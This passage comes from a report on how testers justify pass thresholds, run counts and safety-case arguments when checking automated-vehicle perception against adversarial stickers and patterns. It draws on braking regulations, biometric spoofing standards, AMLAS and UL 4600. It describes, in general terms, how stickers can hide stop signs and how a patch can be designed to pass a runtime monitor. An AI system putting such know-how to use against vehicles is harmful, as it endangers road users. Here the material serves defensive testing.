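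*Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (2025) examines defences that guarantee detection of patch attacks, and finds that the certified accuracy of one group of these defences falls markedly as the patch grows. That group's certified accuracy was also lower on German traffic signs than on two collections of general photographs, although ordinary accuracy was generally higher on the signs. High ordinary accuracy therefore does not imply high certified accuracy.

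The software that produces the proofs can have bugs too. Talluri cites a benchmark that exposed bugs in three established verification programs. A tester who relies on a certificate should still attack the certified images, because one successful attack would show that the certificate is wrong.

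## What can comparable evaluations supply?

A tester who can't derive a threshold from an acceptable level of harm, or who distrusts the result, can look at what other evaluations have required. Regulators and industry bodies have decided how often an emergency brake may fail on a test track, how fast a human driver should react and how often a fake finger may unlock a phone. None of these decisions dealt with adversarial attacks on perception systems, such as stickers on traffic signs, so the tester has to work out which parts of them apply.

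### Repeat rules for emergency braking

UN Regulation No. 152 covers automatic emergency braking in cars and vans. Its rule on repeated runs is in paragraph 6.10 (Official Journal of the European Union, 2024). A test situation is one set-up at one speed with one load, such as a lightly loaded car approaching a child dummy at 42 km/h. The tester runs each situation twice. If one of the two runs fails, the tester may repeat the test once, and the car passes the situation if two runs succeed. The regulation also caps failed runs at 10% of all runs with a car as the target, 10% with a pedestrian and 20% with a bicycle.

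The Australian Department of Infrastructure's *Australian Design Rule 98/02*, a consultation draft that reproduces the UN regulation in English, lists the test speeds. For a passenger car, these speeds make 22 situations, or 44 runs without repeats.

Two or three runs provide very little evidence about the failure rate in one situation. If both runs succeed, the one-sided 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 78%. If one fails and the repeat succeeds, the bound is 86%. A car that fails half of its runs has a 50% chance of passing. The categories are more informative because they pool several situations. The table assumes independent runs and the same failure rate in every situation.

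| Target | Runs without repeats | Failed runs allowed | Passes if true rate is 5% | Passes if true rate is 10% | Passes if true rate is 20% | Upper bound if it just passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 20 | 2 | 88% | 58% | 14% | 25% |
| Pedestrian | 12 | 1 | 86% | 62% | 23% | 32% |
| Bicycle | 12 | 3 | 96% | 84% | 49% | 41% |

The rule rejects nearly all bad braking systems but passes many mediocre ones. A car that fails 20% of its runs has less than a 2% chance of passing all three categories, while one that fails 10% has about a 30% chance.

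Paragraph 6.10 gives no reason for the 10% or the 20%, but its history suggests they were a negotiated compromise. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the carmakers' association OICA supported a "statistical approach" to failed tests, but the UNECE working party first deleted the paragraph and put off the decision. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R152* (2020) records a later proposal, which UNECE adopted, on the number of runs and the assessment of failures. A further supplement came before the UNECE forum in March 2025, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a Supplement 4 to the 02 series of amendments*, so the latest text is worth checking before citing the rule.

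The small number of runs is easier to defend for braking than for attacks, because the regulation requires other evidence in addition to the 44 runs. The manufacturer must document that the system works reliably and analyse the cause of every failed run with the technical service. If the cause was not a fault in the test set-up, the technical service may test at other speeds.

Seiniger, of Germany's federal highway research institute, explains in *Automatic Braking Systems and Blind Spot as Examples for New Approaches* that small test sets work for classical mechanical systems. Their results get steadily worse as the test gets harder, so a pass in the worst case covers the easier cases. This does not hold for programmable systems, and a fixed set of tests also encourages manufacturers to optimise for it, as the 2015 emissions scandal showed. Newer regulations therefore specify the required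 performance over the whole operating range and let authorities test anywhere within it. Seiniger adds that market surveillance authorities can test the system again after approval, using different tests.

Seiniger also explains that repeats are allowed because artificial targets never fully represent reality and can themselves cause malfunctions, so a car should not fail because of a bad dummy. This argument doesn't apply to an attack test, where the printed sticker is the actual attack. If the sticker hides a sign in one run out of three, the attacker has succeeded once, and the tester should record that run as a failure. A repeat makes sense only if the test itself went wrong, for example because the sticker came loose.

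Regulation No. 152 is more useful for defining success. In the specified conditions, a lightly loaded car must avoid a crossing pedestrian completely at speeds up to 42 km/h, and at 60 km/h it may hit the pedestrian at no more than 35 km/h. The conditions include good light, a dry road, and a single unobstructed pedestrian with a human silhouette and way of moving, but none concerns clothing. A pedestrian in a jacket with an adversarial pattern meets all of them, so on a literal reading the car must brake for that person as for anyone else, even though the standard tests use an ordinary dummy. A tester can use these impact speeds as the pass criterion for one attacked run and calculate the number of runs separately.

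### The competent and careful driver

Regulators also compare automated vehicles with human drivers. The Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association's *Automated Driving Safety Evaluation Framework* (2022) starts from the UNECE principle that an automated vehicle must not cause injuries or deaths that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable. An accident counts as preventable if a competent and careful human driver would have avoided it. UN Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping, includes a similar driver model as guidance.

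The model turns this imaginary driver into a few numbers:

- The driver takes 0.4 seconds to perceive a risk. The figure comes from a simulator study in which 20 ordinary drivers met a car cutting in. They took about 0.8 seconds the first time and 0.4 the second, when they were on their guard.
- Another 0.75 seconds pass before the brakes take effect. Japanese police and courts use this figure.
- Braking builds up over 0.6 seconds to 0.774 g. Ordinary drivers reached 0.689 g in Japanese tests, and drivers with special training reached 0.774 g.

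At 60 km/h, this driver needs about 42 metres to stop and travels 19 of them before the brakes take effect. The association runs the model through many combinations of speed and distance and marks those in which the modelled driver avoids a collision. The automated vehicle must avoid a collision in every marked combination.

Each number in the model has a source, and critics can challenge each one separately. Choosing 0.4 seconds instead of 0.8, for example, assumes an alert driver and makes the standard stricter by almost 7 metres at 60 km/h. For each scenario, the model sets a boundary inside which no collisions are permitted. But it does not set a permitted failure rate or specify how many test runs would demonstrate that a system meets the zero-collision requirement.

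For attack tests, the human model can at least supply the deadline by which the system must recognise a patched pedestrian.

Whether human performance can also set the threshold depends on the attack. The Japanese association wants vehicles to avoid the same collisions even when something disturbs their perception. The disturbances it considers are glare, dirt, rain and badly mounted sensors, all of which can be measured against physical limits. Many adversarial patterns, however, hardly affect people. A driver can still read a stop sign with a few odd stickers on it, so a strict human baseline would require close to 100% accuracy under attack. An accident caused by such stickers is foreseeable, because researchers have published the attack, and preventable, because a human would have stopped. By the association's logic, no such accident is acceptable, and probably no current camera system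 would pass.

That conclusion is harsh but not absurd, since other road users have no reason to excuse a network for misreading a sign that every human reads easily. But the comparison is uneven, because the network faces a pattern optimised to defeat it while the average human faces no attack. A fairer comparison would test people against attacks that work on people, such as removing a sign, turning it round or covering it with a branch. A driver who doesn't know the junction may well miss the sign, while a car with a good map may not. Human performance under those attacks could reasonably inform a tolerance for total harm from sabotage, but it would not give a floor for one particular sticker.

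People can also help check the attack budget. The tester shows a panel the attacked images, at the size and for the length of time a driver would see them, and asks what the sign says. If most of the panel can't tell, the attack has destroyed the information instead of exploiting a weakness in the network, and the budget is too large for a test of robustness. This check would have helped settle whether the budget of 0.3 in the German audit was reasonable.

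### Fake fingers and masks

Biometrics is the closest comparable field with established numerical limits. In a *presentation attack*, someone holds a fake finger to a fingerprint reader or wears a mask in front of a face camera. As with an adversarial sticker, the attacker changes what the sensor captures without tampering with the electronics.

ISO/IEC 30107-3, the standard for testing how well biometric systems detect fakes, covers measurement and reporting but sets no pass mark. Its central rule is to calculate the error rate separately for each type of fake, such as silicone fingers or paper photographs, and to report the worst rate for a given level of attacker effort. This matches the rule of counting the worst attack in a perception test.

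The FIDO Alliance, an industry body that certifies login technology, set its first biometric requirements in 2018. They called for tests with 14 types of attack, six simple and eight requiring more skill, and allowed each type to succeed at most 20% of the time. FIDO has since revised its requirements, so the 20% limit is an example of how such a rule works, not a recommended threshold.

The limit per type makes a large difference. If one of 14 materials always fools the reader and the others never do, the average success rate is 7%, well below 20%, but the product fails because of that one material. A sign recognition test could use the same structure: a minimum number of attack types, a spread from cheap to expensive ones, and a limit for each type. Biometric laboratories also copy the features of several people for each type of fake, because a reader may reject a copy of one person's finger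 and accept a copy of another's. The equivalent for sign recognition is to try each type of patch on several signs, with several patterns.

The percentage doesn't transfer to stop-sign attacks because the consequences are so different. A phone typically allows a few attempts and then asks for a code. Even so, a fake fingerprint that works 20% of the time has a 67% chance of succeeding within five independent attempts. The thief also has to obtain the phone and a copy of its owner's fingerprint, and gains access to only one device. A single sticker on a stop sign acts on every car that passes, and there is no fallback equivalent to the phone's code. If 90 cars pass each day, a 20% success rate means 18 missed stop signs a day.

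### Published results and the previous version

Benchmarks, which are public test sets with published scores, show roughly what is possible. Suppose the best published defence recognises 60% of signs under a certain attack and budget, and a manufacturer reports 95% for its own system. The system may be that good, but it is more likely that the attack was weak, because many defences have failed once they were attacked properly. The tester should ask to run the published attack code, adapted to the system, before accepting the figure.

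Published scores are much less suitable as thresholds. Laboratory results are a poor guide to production cars, and a fixed system's accuracy falls over time as attacks improve. A threshold from an old results table can therefore be too strict, because the reference system itself would no longer reach it under today's attacks.

The previous version of the same system is a better match. It has the same task, cameras and planning software, and the manufacturer has records of how it behaved on the road. The tester can run both versions in the same scenarios and use the paired non-inferiority test to check whether the new one is not much worse.

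Each version needs an attack designed against it, because reusing the old version's attack can hide a loss of robustness. In an invented example, the old version recognises 94% of signs under the strongest patches the tester could design against it. The new version recognises 97% with those patches, but only 91% when the tester designs patches against it, which is 3 points worse than the old version.

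Small losses can also add up. If each version is allowed to be 2 points worse than the last, five updates can take a system from 94% to 84% without a single failed test. Drug regulators call this biocreep. The remedy is to compare all later versions with one fixed version, or to require an absolute minimum score alongside the comparison. If the old version never underwent an attack test, its lack of known incidents proves little, since perhaps nobody has tried to attack it.

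### Were the two tests equally hard?

A score from another evaluation is useful only if its attack was about as hard as the tester's own. Weng, Castillo and colleagues (2022), in *On the Comparability and Optimal Aggressiveness of the Adversarial Scenario-based Safety Testing*, show that this is more difficult to judge than it seems. They study tests of robots, including automated vehicles, in which the tester can't inspect the system's inner workings.

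Their first result concerns tests that choose from the same set of situations and actions, but in a different order or with different probabilities. Testers usually assume that going for dangerous situations first finds failures sooner. Weng and colleagues prove that, averaged over every conceivable system, it doesn't:

Σ P(g | f, m, T₁) = Σ P(g | f, m, T₂), summed over all systems f.

Here g is a sequence of results after m different runs, and T₁ and T₂ are the two tests. For every system for which a situation is dangerous, there is another conceivable system for which it is harmless, and the differences cancel out. The proof adapts the "no free lunch" theorem from optimisation, the equivalent result for search methods.

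Real perception systems resemble one another more than systems drawn at random from every conceivable one would, which is why a patch designed for one network sometimes fools another. Weng and colleagues accept that targeted tests often work in practice, because testers know something about the system. Adaptive attacks rely on such knowledge, so the theorem is not an argument against them. It does give a reason not to treat a collection of hard scenarios as equally hard for every system. If a laboratory built its collection by searching for the failures of system A, a score of 92% for system B may only mean that B fails in other scenarios.

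Two tests that allow different actions can differ in difficulty. Weng and colleagues want a system that is safe under the harder test to also be safe under the easier one, a property that testers take for granted. They reject the two usual measures of difficulty. A larger action, such as sharper braking by the car in front, is not always more dangerous, and a higher failure rate is not enough to make a test harder.

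Their definition builds this in. For each test, they look for the *almost safe set*, the starting conditions from which the system stays out of trouble except with a small probability ε. Test 1 is more aggressive than test 2 if its almost safe set Φ₁ lies entirely within the other:

Φ₁ ⊂ Φ₂.

In a test of 400 stop-sign scenarios, sticker A might defeat the system in 40 and sticker B in 20. If all 20 are among the 40, A is the more aggressive attack in this sense, and a tester who has run A learns nothing more by running B. If 15 of the 20 are not among the 40, neither attack is more aggressive, even though A has twice the failure rate. A system could then be repaired against A and still fail against B in those 15 scenarios.

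Weng and colleagues also give a way to compare two tests without mapping both sets in full, and a simplified version suits perception tests. The tester randomly samples scenarios that the system survived under the tester's own attack and runs the other laboratory's attack on them. The required sample size is the same as for any test that allows no failures. If 59 such scenarios produce no failure, the tester can be 95% confident that the other attack would defeat the system in fewer than 5% of the scenarios it survived under the tester's attack. A single failure shows that the other attack can cause failures that the tester's attack missed, and the test plan should then include both.

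This comparison holds only for the system tested. Weng and colleagues acknowledge that mapping the sets in full becomes impractical as the number of variables grows. A camera image has a great many variables. Their case studies cover a two-legged robot that has to keep walking while being pushed, and software that makes driving decisions. It is an open question how well the full method would work for attacks on cameras.

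### A checklist for comparability

Before borrowing a number, the tester should compare the two evaluations on seven points.

| Point | What has to match | Example of a mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| Task | The input and the required output | Finding a sign in a full camera image; naming a sign in a cropped one |
| Metric | The definition of success and the way of averaging | Share of signs recognised; average precision |
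| Threat model | What the attacker knows, can change and wants | Patch designed on a public network; patch designed on the system under test |
| Attack budget | Patch size, pixel change, search steps and restarts | Pixel change of 0.03; pixel change of 0.3 |
| Unit of test | What counts as one trial | One frame; one approach |
| Operational design domain | Light, weather, speed and types of sign | Sunshine at 5 mph; dusk at 30 mph |
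| Consequence of failure | What happens next and who can correct it | Wrong symbol on a display; car drives through the junction |

The tester can use the other laboratory's raw data to correct some mismatches. They can group frames into approaches, score success by a different rule, and weight scenarios to match another mix of light and weather.

A difference in attacks can't be adjusted for in this way, but knowing which attack was stronger may still help. If the reference system reached only 70% under a weaker attack in the same scenarios, its result isn't evidence that 90% is achievable under a stronger one.

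A comparable evaluation cannot supply the percentage if the consequences of failure differ, even if everything else matches. For example, emergency braking uses the same cameras on the same road as sign recognition, but an attentive driver can often compensate when the brake fails to act, while a driverless car has nobody to do so.

### Is "as good as the state of the art" good enough?

A manufacturer might argue that its system should pass if it is as robust as the best comparable system. This standard has merit, because a threshold that no system can meet would be unfair and would keep useful functions off the road. The EU's rules for automated vehicles require manufacturers to consider the state of the art, among other things, when they set acceptance criteria. The standard also rises automatically as technology improves. Regulators achieve something similar by revising their requirements.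 GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R152* shows that UNECE followed the original regulation with stricter pedestrian requirements, and then with tests for bicycles in 2021.

The bicycle tests also show the weakness of the approach. A car is allowed to fail 20% of the runs with a bicycle but only 10% of those with a pedestrian. At 60 km/h, it is allowed to hit a cyclist at up to 40 km/h but a pedestrian at no more than 35 km/h. Cyclists are surely no less fragile than pedestrians. The most likely explanation is that crossing bicycles were harder for the cars of the time to detect, and the limits were set to match what the technology could do. That may be a sensible way to introduce a new requirement for a driver-assistance system, but it gives little guidance on how many collisions with cyclists are acceptable.

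The gap between the best available performance and acceptable performance may be much wider under attack. Suppose five systems on the market recognise between 40% and 60% of stop signs with adversarial patches. A new system that recognises 62% would be the best available, but it would still miss 38 signs in 100 and fall far short if the harm calculation requires 99%. A purely comparative standard also gives manufacturers little reason to improve as long as their competitors don't.

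A comparison shows whether the manufacturer has done what others have shown to be possible. If its system falls well short, the manufacturer has no good excuse, even if the system meets the harm limit. But a comparison can't show that the system is safe enough, which is the purpose of the harm limit. If no system meets that limit, the manufacturer can add a map or a second type of sensor, restrict where the vehicle operates, or leave the decision to a driver. These responses are better than lowering the limit. If none of them is enough, the function isn't ready.

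### Checking a threshold or replacing it

A tester who has derived a threshold from harm should use comparable evaluations only to check it. If good existing systems score close to the threshold, that is mildly reassuring. If they all score far below it, the tester should recheck the attack budget and the assumed probability of harm. If both are sound, the tester should keep the threshold and conclude that the systems are not robust enough. If they all score far above it, the threshold is probably too lenient, because a manufacturer could meet it with a much worse system than those already available.

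Sometimes a tester cannot derive a threshold because there is no usable estimate of how often a failure causes harm and no authority has stated what it would tolerate. A threshold from a comparable evaluation can then serve temporarily, provided that the evaluation passes the checklist and either the consequences of failure are mild or a driver can correct the failure. The tester should record that the threshold is borrowed, name its source and set a date for reviewing it. For a vehicle without a driver, a borrowed threshold seems hard to justify as the only basis for a pass.

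The reference score is an estimate. A system that recognised 94% of signs in 400 scenarios has a 95% interval of roughly 91% to 96%. If the tester makes 94% the threshold and compares only measured scores, an equally good system will miss it about half the time. Using the lower end of the interval instead would set a lower threshold when the reference evaluation had fewer scenarios, because the interval would be wider. Where the reference system is available, the tester should run both systems in the same scenarios and set a margin for the difference between their scores.

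Earlier evaluations can supply planning values for choosing a sample size, namely their failure rates and the share of scenarios in which the attacked and unattacked runs differed. Their run counts are less useful, because a count such as the 44 braking runs reflects a compromise about one kind of test, and a tester who copies it will get similarly wide bounds.

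## How does a safety case justify the chosen numbers?

A safety case combines the reasons for the threshold, the sample size and the list of attacks into one argument that the system is safe enough for a stated use, so an assessor can see what each number depends on. Before that, the reasons are usually in separate documents. An accident researcher estimated how often a missed sign causes a crash, a statistician calculated the number of approaches, and a security engineer decided how large the sticker could be.

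A safety case needs an argument as well as test reports. *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (2025), a paper on automated vehicles, treats collecting the evidence and writing the argument as separate tasks. Whoever writes the argument has to explain how each document helps to show the absence of unreasonable risk.

### Claims, evidence and assumptions

Engineers often draw safety cases in Goal Structuring Notation, a standard type of diagram that Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, also use. It has a few basic parts:

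- A *claim* is a statement that can be true or false, such as "the recogniser loses fewer than 10% of attacked stop signs".
- A *strategy* explains why several smaller claims together support a larger one.
- *Evidence*, such as a test report, supports the smallest claims.
- *Context* records the conditions in which a claim is meant to hold.
- *Assumptions* are statements that the argument needs but does not prove.

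A robustness test sits at the bottom of a safety case, as evidence for one claim about the recogniser. The pass threshold is part of that claim, while the attack budget and the operational design domain are part of its context. The test can show that the recogniser reached 90%, but the claim that 90% was the right threshold needs its own evidence. In the German audit, the only support for that second claim was one sentence about heavy rain.

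Paterson and colleagues use a traffic sign detector to show why a score alone is weak evidence of safety. If the detector misses a stop sign, the car may enter a junction at speed. If it reads a sign correctly but puts it in the wrong place, the car may brake on a motorway for a sign that applies only to the exit. A score based on labels would count the second case as correct.

### What AMLAS and the standards ask for

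*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, a method from the University of York (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021), gives the most detailed instructions for a machine-learning component. It divides the work into six stages: scope, safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. Each stage produces one part of the argument. The safety requirements must always cover performance and robustness, and must concern outputs that matter for safety. Misreading a 40 mph sign as 30, for example, matters less than misreading it as 70. The developer must verify every requirement at least once, using data that the development team has not seen.

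The acceptable level of risk is an input to AMLAS. Hawkins and colleagues say it can come from an existing system, standards, or the views of experts and users. The argument for the component then assumes that the requirements it received are correct, and the safety case for the whole vehicle must prove that they are. This division of work is sensible, but neither document justifies the threshold if the vehicle team copies its figure from the component team.

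AMLAS suggests checking a threshold by simulating a component that meets the requirement and observing how the rest of the system behaves. For a 90% floor, the simulated recogniser would miss exactly 10% of attacked signs, preferably for the car's whole approach to each one. If the car runs too many stop signs, the floor is too low, and the developer learns this before training a network.

The method covers attackers only briefly. Hawkins and colleagues define robustness as performing well on inputs that differ from the training data but resemble it, such as images of flooded roads or images from a faulty sensor. Adversarial behaviour appears only at the deployment stage, as one possible source of bad inputs. Security requirements count as safety requirements if they affect how dangerous the output can be. Protection against a sticker that hides a stop sign clearly qualifies, but a developer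 could follow the template closely without testing for such stickers.

UL 4600, an American standard, is broader and applies to vehicles and other products that operate without human supervision, according to UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023). *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard* explains that the standard contains criteria for assessing a safety case but does not prescribe its form. The standard's lists of topics are deliberately incomplete, and the scope text on GlobalSpec describes the requirements as necessary but possibly not sufficient. A developer therefore can't justify omitting an attack by saying that the standard doesn't list it.

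In *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations*, Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner report that UL 4600 names adversarial vulnerability and requires rigorous justification of safety claims, and that ISO/PAS 8800, the car industry's specification on AI, recommends redundancy, robustness testing and more varied training data against such weaknesses. ISO/TS 5083 covers the automated driving system as a whole. *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (2026) presents UL 4600 and ISO/TS 5083 as complementary, on the grounds that ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 are insufficient for higher levels of automation.

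### A worked argument for a stop sign recogniser

Suppose a driverless car reads stop signs with a camera. The top claim of its safety case is that attacks on these signs create no unreasonable risk in the town where the car operates. The numbers below are invented.

An authority has accepted harm in at most 1 of 1,000 attacked approaches. If running a stop sign leads to harm 1 time in 5, the car may run 0.5% of attacked signs. The manufacturer claims that a map and other protections will still stop the car at 95% of the signs the recogniser misses. The recogniser may therefore miss 0.5% / 5% = 10% of attacked signs, so the floor for its recognition rate is 90%. In a test of 360 attacked approaches, it misses 20 signs. The one-sided 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 8%, which is below the 10% limit.

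| Sub-claim | Evidence | Finding that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The 90% floor is strict enough | Accident data for the 1-in-5 figure; the authority's decision on tolerable harm; simulation of a recogniser that loses 10% | Running a stop sign causes harm more often at the junctions an attacker would choose |
| The sample is large enough | A plan dated before the test; the upper bound of 8% | Many approaches shared a sign or a patch |
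| The scenarios are representative | Traffic counts by light and weather; the record of the random selection | A common condition, such as low sun, is missing |
| The attacks are strong enough | Attacks designed with full access to the network; failure rates that level off as the search continues | Another team defeats many more approaches within the same attack budget |
| Other protections contain the remaining failures | Tests of the whole car with the stickers in place | The same sticker defeats the backup, or the map lacks the sign |

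With the upper bound of 8%, the estimated risk of harm per attacked approach is 8% × 5% × 20% = 0.08%, just within the limit of 0.1%. Any of the five findings could remove this margin. If running a sign at the chosen junctions causes harm in 50% of cases rather than 20%, the recogniser may lose only 4% of attacked signs. The same recogniser, with the same 20 losses out of 360, would then fail the test.

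The sample-size claim could also fail if the approaches were not independent. If each sign were used for four approaches that always succeeded or failed together, the 360 approaches would count as only 90 independent ones, and the upper bound would rise to about 11%, above the 10% limit.

For the scenario claim, Neurohr and colleagues want experts to argue why the data collection sites represent the intended domain, and to give a reason for each type of scenario they leave out. Combinations of conditions are easy to overlook. In one simulation by Vassilev and colleagues, the car approached an altered stop sign in severe sun glare, and the networks never met the detection criterion. A plan that tests stickers only in good light, and glare only on clean signs, would miss this scenario.

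The calculation also multiplies two uncertain numbers, the 8% and the 5%. If each is a 95% upper bound, the chance that at least one is too low could be as high as 10%. Using 97.5% confidence for each keeps that chance to at most 5%. The backup then needs 72 runs without a failure instead of 59. Putting "95% confidence" next to the top claim would still be misleading, because the 1-in-5 figure and the strength of the attacks have no comparable confidence level.

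### When other protections justify a lower threshold

The worked example shows how much a backup can lower the requirement. Let t be the tolerable probability of harm per attacked approach, h the probability that running a sign causes harm, and q the share of lost signs that the other protections also miss. Then

permitted failure rate of the recogniser = t / (q × h).

With t = 0.001 and h = 0.2, the floor is 99.5% if there is no backup (q = 1), 97.5% if the backup misses one lost sign in five, and 90% if it misses one in twenty. Most of the justification for a 90% floor therefore has to come from tests of the backup.

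Hawkins and colleagues accept that redundancy can reduce the burden on a machine-learning component, but they refer to redundancy from components that do not use machine learning. This restriction makes sense because the same attack can defeat two networks. Suppose the recogniser loses 8% of attacked signs and a second camera network loses 5%. If these failures are independent, both networks lose the same sign in 0.4% of approaches. But if every patch that defeats the second network also defeats the first, both fail in 5%. The backup then misses 5 of every 8 signs the recogniser loses, so q is 62.5%, and the recogniser's floor rises to 99.2%.

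The manufacturer must therefore show that one attack does not defeat both protections before lowering the floor. The backup matters only when the recogniser has failed, and at the failure rate in the example, collecting 59 lost signs would take more than 1,000 attacked approaches. A tester can save time by forcing the recogniser to report "no sign" and checking whether the car still stops. The sticker must stay on the sign during these runs, and its designer should try to defeat the whole car, including the backup. The sample should also include the approaches in which the recogniser really failed, because the same glare or overhanging branch may also impair the backup.

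How much credit each protection deserves depends on the attack:

- *Map data.* A sticker can't alter a map that the car already stores, but the map has to contain the sign. New signs and temporary signs at roadworks may be missing. If the manufacturer updates the map from the fleet's own cameras, a sticker that stays up for weeks could even remove the sign from the map. A car that trusts its map over its camera will ignore most fake signs, but may also ignore a genuine temporary one.
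- *Sensor fusion.* Lidar, which measures distances with laser light, may recognise the octagonal outline of a stop sign, but it usually can't read the number on a speed limit sign. It is more useful for a pedestrian in an adversarial jacket, whose body still reflects the laser.
- *Speed limits.* Driving slowly gives the recogniser more time and makes crashes less severe. This protection fails if the car takes its speed from the attacked sign, as in the case of the Tesla that read 35 mph as 85.
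- *A driver.* Hawkins and colleagues allow credit for human oversight but warn about automation bias, people's tendency to trust a machine too much. A driverless car gets no such credit.

Pavlitska and colleagues work through part of this reasoning by combining hazard analysis with threat analysis. They consider a sticker on a vehicle that makes the network see an empty road. They rate the impact as high, the feasibility as medium because the attacker has to get close to the vehicle, and the resulting risk as high. In the hazard analysis, crafted inputs get the worst rating for controllability because no driver can take over. Doing both analyses together makes it less likely that each team will assume the other is dealing with the sticker.

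### What triggers a retest

A safety case is valid only while its assumptions are true. *ANSI/UL 4600 Basics* (2020), a set of slides, recommends indicators that track whether the vehicle behaves safely, whether the assumptions in the safety case are true and whether field data look as expected. The structure of the argument shows which claims an event affects and how much of the test has to be repeated.

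| Event | Claims to reopen | New work needed |
|---|---|---|
| The manufacturer retrains the recogniser | Sample, attacks, other protections | A full test with attacks designed for the new network |
| The manufacturer changes the map or tracking software | Other protections | Tests of the whole car with stickers in place |
| Researchers publish a new attack | Attacks, other protections | The new attack on approaches that the system survived |
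| The car moves to another town | Threshold, scenarios, other protections | New traffic counts, a new sample and a check of the map |
| Attacks become more common than expected | Threshold | A new decision on tolerable harm |

A retrained network needs a full test even if the change is small. Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues point out in *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles* (2024) that fine-tuning changes a network's weights and so makes earlier validation obsolete. The AMLAS deployment stage also applies to every update. A manufacturer that updates its cars monthly can't repeat months of track tests each time. It could automate the digital attacks, release fewer updates to the recogniser, or keep the old network until the new one has passed.

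A new attack doesn't always require a full test. If the network is unchanged, the tester can first try the attack on 59 randomly chosen approaches that the system survived, as with another laboratory's attack. If the system fails on any of them, the tester has to run the new attack on all 360 approaches to get a new failure rate.

A car can measure some driving conditions directly while on the road, but no sensor measures whether an attacker is present. Hawkins and colleagues describe a self-driving car whose safety argument assumes that it uses its pedestrian detector only in daylight. The car measures the light and hands over to the driver when it gets too dark. For attacks, many systems compare incoming images with the training data, and Sahu and Carlan propose such a runtime monitor for inputs that the tests did not cover. They add that cases which pass the monitor but still defeat the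 system indicate the remaining risk. An attacker who knows about the monitor can design a sticker to pass it, so the monitor also needs an attack test.

Attackers will find it harder to avoid a disagreement with the map. If cars suddenly stop detecting a mapped stop sign, someone should investigate, whether the sign has a sticker on it, is hidden by a branch or has been stolen. Reports of these disagreements also give a rough count of attacks. The earlier harm budget of 1 event in 100 million hours, at a 0.08% risk per attacked approach, allows one attack encounter per 80,000 hours. A fleet of a million cars, each driving an hour a day, would reach this limit at about 12 encounters a day. If the manufacturer thinks its reports catch half of all attacks, it should set the alarm at six reports a day.

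Ullrich and colleagues say that when an assumption fails, one can either restrict the system to conditions where the assumption still holds or change the method. Restricting the system is usually faster. For example, the manufacturer could keep its cars away from junctions with unmapped signs while the laboratory repeats the test.

### The numbers in published safety cases

Few complete safety cases for a perception component are public. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) is one of the most thorough. SMIRK is a pedestrian emergency braking system that exists only in simulation. Its developers followed AMLAS and produced all 34 documents the method prescribes.

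SMIRK's main performance requirement is an accuracy of 93% for pedestrians within 80 metres. The figure comes from the AMLAS guidance, which uses it to illustrate what a requirement might look like. The SMIRK team checked it in a feasibility analysis and later in system tests, but a feasibility analysis mainly shows that a system can reach a figure. The figure did not come from an estimate of harm.

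Another requirement is that in 99% of five-image sequences, the system misses a pedestrian in at most one image. If misses were independent and occurred in 7% of images, only about 96% of sequences would comply. To reach 99%, the system could miss a pedestrian in only about 3.3% of images. Both requirements may be reasonable, but the 93% requirement looks much more lenient than the sequence requirement and does not imply it.

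SMIRK's data collection used 4,928 scenarios with pedestrians, which placed eight human figures in each of 616 fixed combinations of movement, direction and distance. These scenarios cover the simulated road well but include only eight different appearances. The requirements say that the system must recognise pedestrians irrespective of their appearance, which taken literally includes adversarial clothing. However, the team gave security a low priority because ISO 21448 excludes it.

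More recent work has paid some attention to robustness. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (2025) lists it as a property to verify in an argument for automated valet parking. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (2026) covers driving models that combine vision, language and action, and leaves robustness to adversarial instructions for future work. Pavlitska and colleagues analyse attacks, but their treatment for the sticker is "physical robustness, adversarial training", with no target score. SMIRK gives numbers but does not cover attacks, so neither work can serve as a precedent for a pass threshold under attack.

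### Criticisms and replies

People who write a safety case want to show that the system is safe, and they may stop looking once they have enough favourable evidence. This confirmation bias is a particular problem for attack tests, because a less thorough search for attacks gives the system a better score. An engineer who spends an extra week improving an adversarial sticker can only weaken the manufacturer's case.

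Writers can also adjust the argument to fit a result they already know. Suppose the upper bound on the failure rate in the worked example had been 12% instead of 8%, and the recogniser had therefore missed its 90% floor. If the manufacturer then claims that the backup catches 96% of lost signs instead of 95%, the permitted failure rate rises from 10% to 12.5%, and the system passes. A test with 59 runs could not distinguish 95% from 96%, and the revised document would look as rigorous as the original.

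The remedy is to fix the assumed values of h and q, the threshold and the sample size in advance, and to record every later change in the safety case with its date and reason. This doesn't fully solve the problem, because a manufacturer that has already attacked its own system in private can set criteria it knows the system will meet. The authority should therefore ask for those earlier results too.

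Independent assessment is the usual safeguard against bias. Hawkins and colleagues require verification to be sufficiently independent of development, and suggest separate teams or organisations for more critical systems. They also keep the verification data from the developers. In an attack test, the attackers need to see the network, but the developers should not see the final stickers until the verdict. SMIRK's two formal inspections used reviewers from the organisations that co-wrote the paper. That is understandable in a research project, but a car on public roads needs reviewers with less interest in a favourable result.

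Independent review is of little use if the reviewers can't check the claims. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a report for the UK's nuclear regulator, warns that opaque behaviour and missing specifications limit what testing can achieve. It recommends analysing the whole system before the AI component. For a car, that would include the map and the brakes, which an assessor can examine with established methods. But to recognise a weak attack, the assessor also needs access to the network, computing time and people who know how to attack the network. SMIRK's developers published their code and 185 gigabytes of annotated images, so anyone can repeat their tests. Carmakers are unlikely to publish this much, but they could give an independent laboratory the same access under a confidentiality agreement.

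The laboratory's task should be to find counter-evidence, and its success can be measured. The SMIRK team used a technique called *capture-recapture* to estimate how much work remained after several reviewers had inspected the same document. The same idea works for attacks. Suppose the manufacturer's team defeats 20 of the 360 approaches in a digital test. An independent team with the same budget defeats 18, and 12 of these are on both lists. The estimated number of vulnerable approaches is

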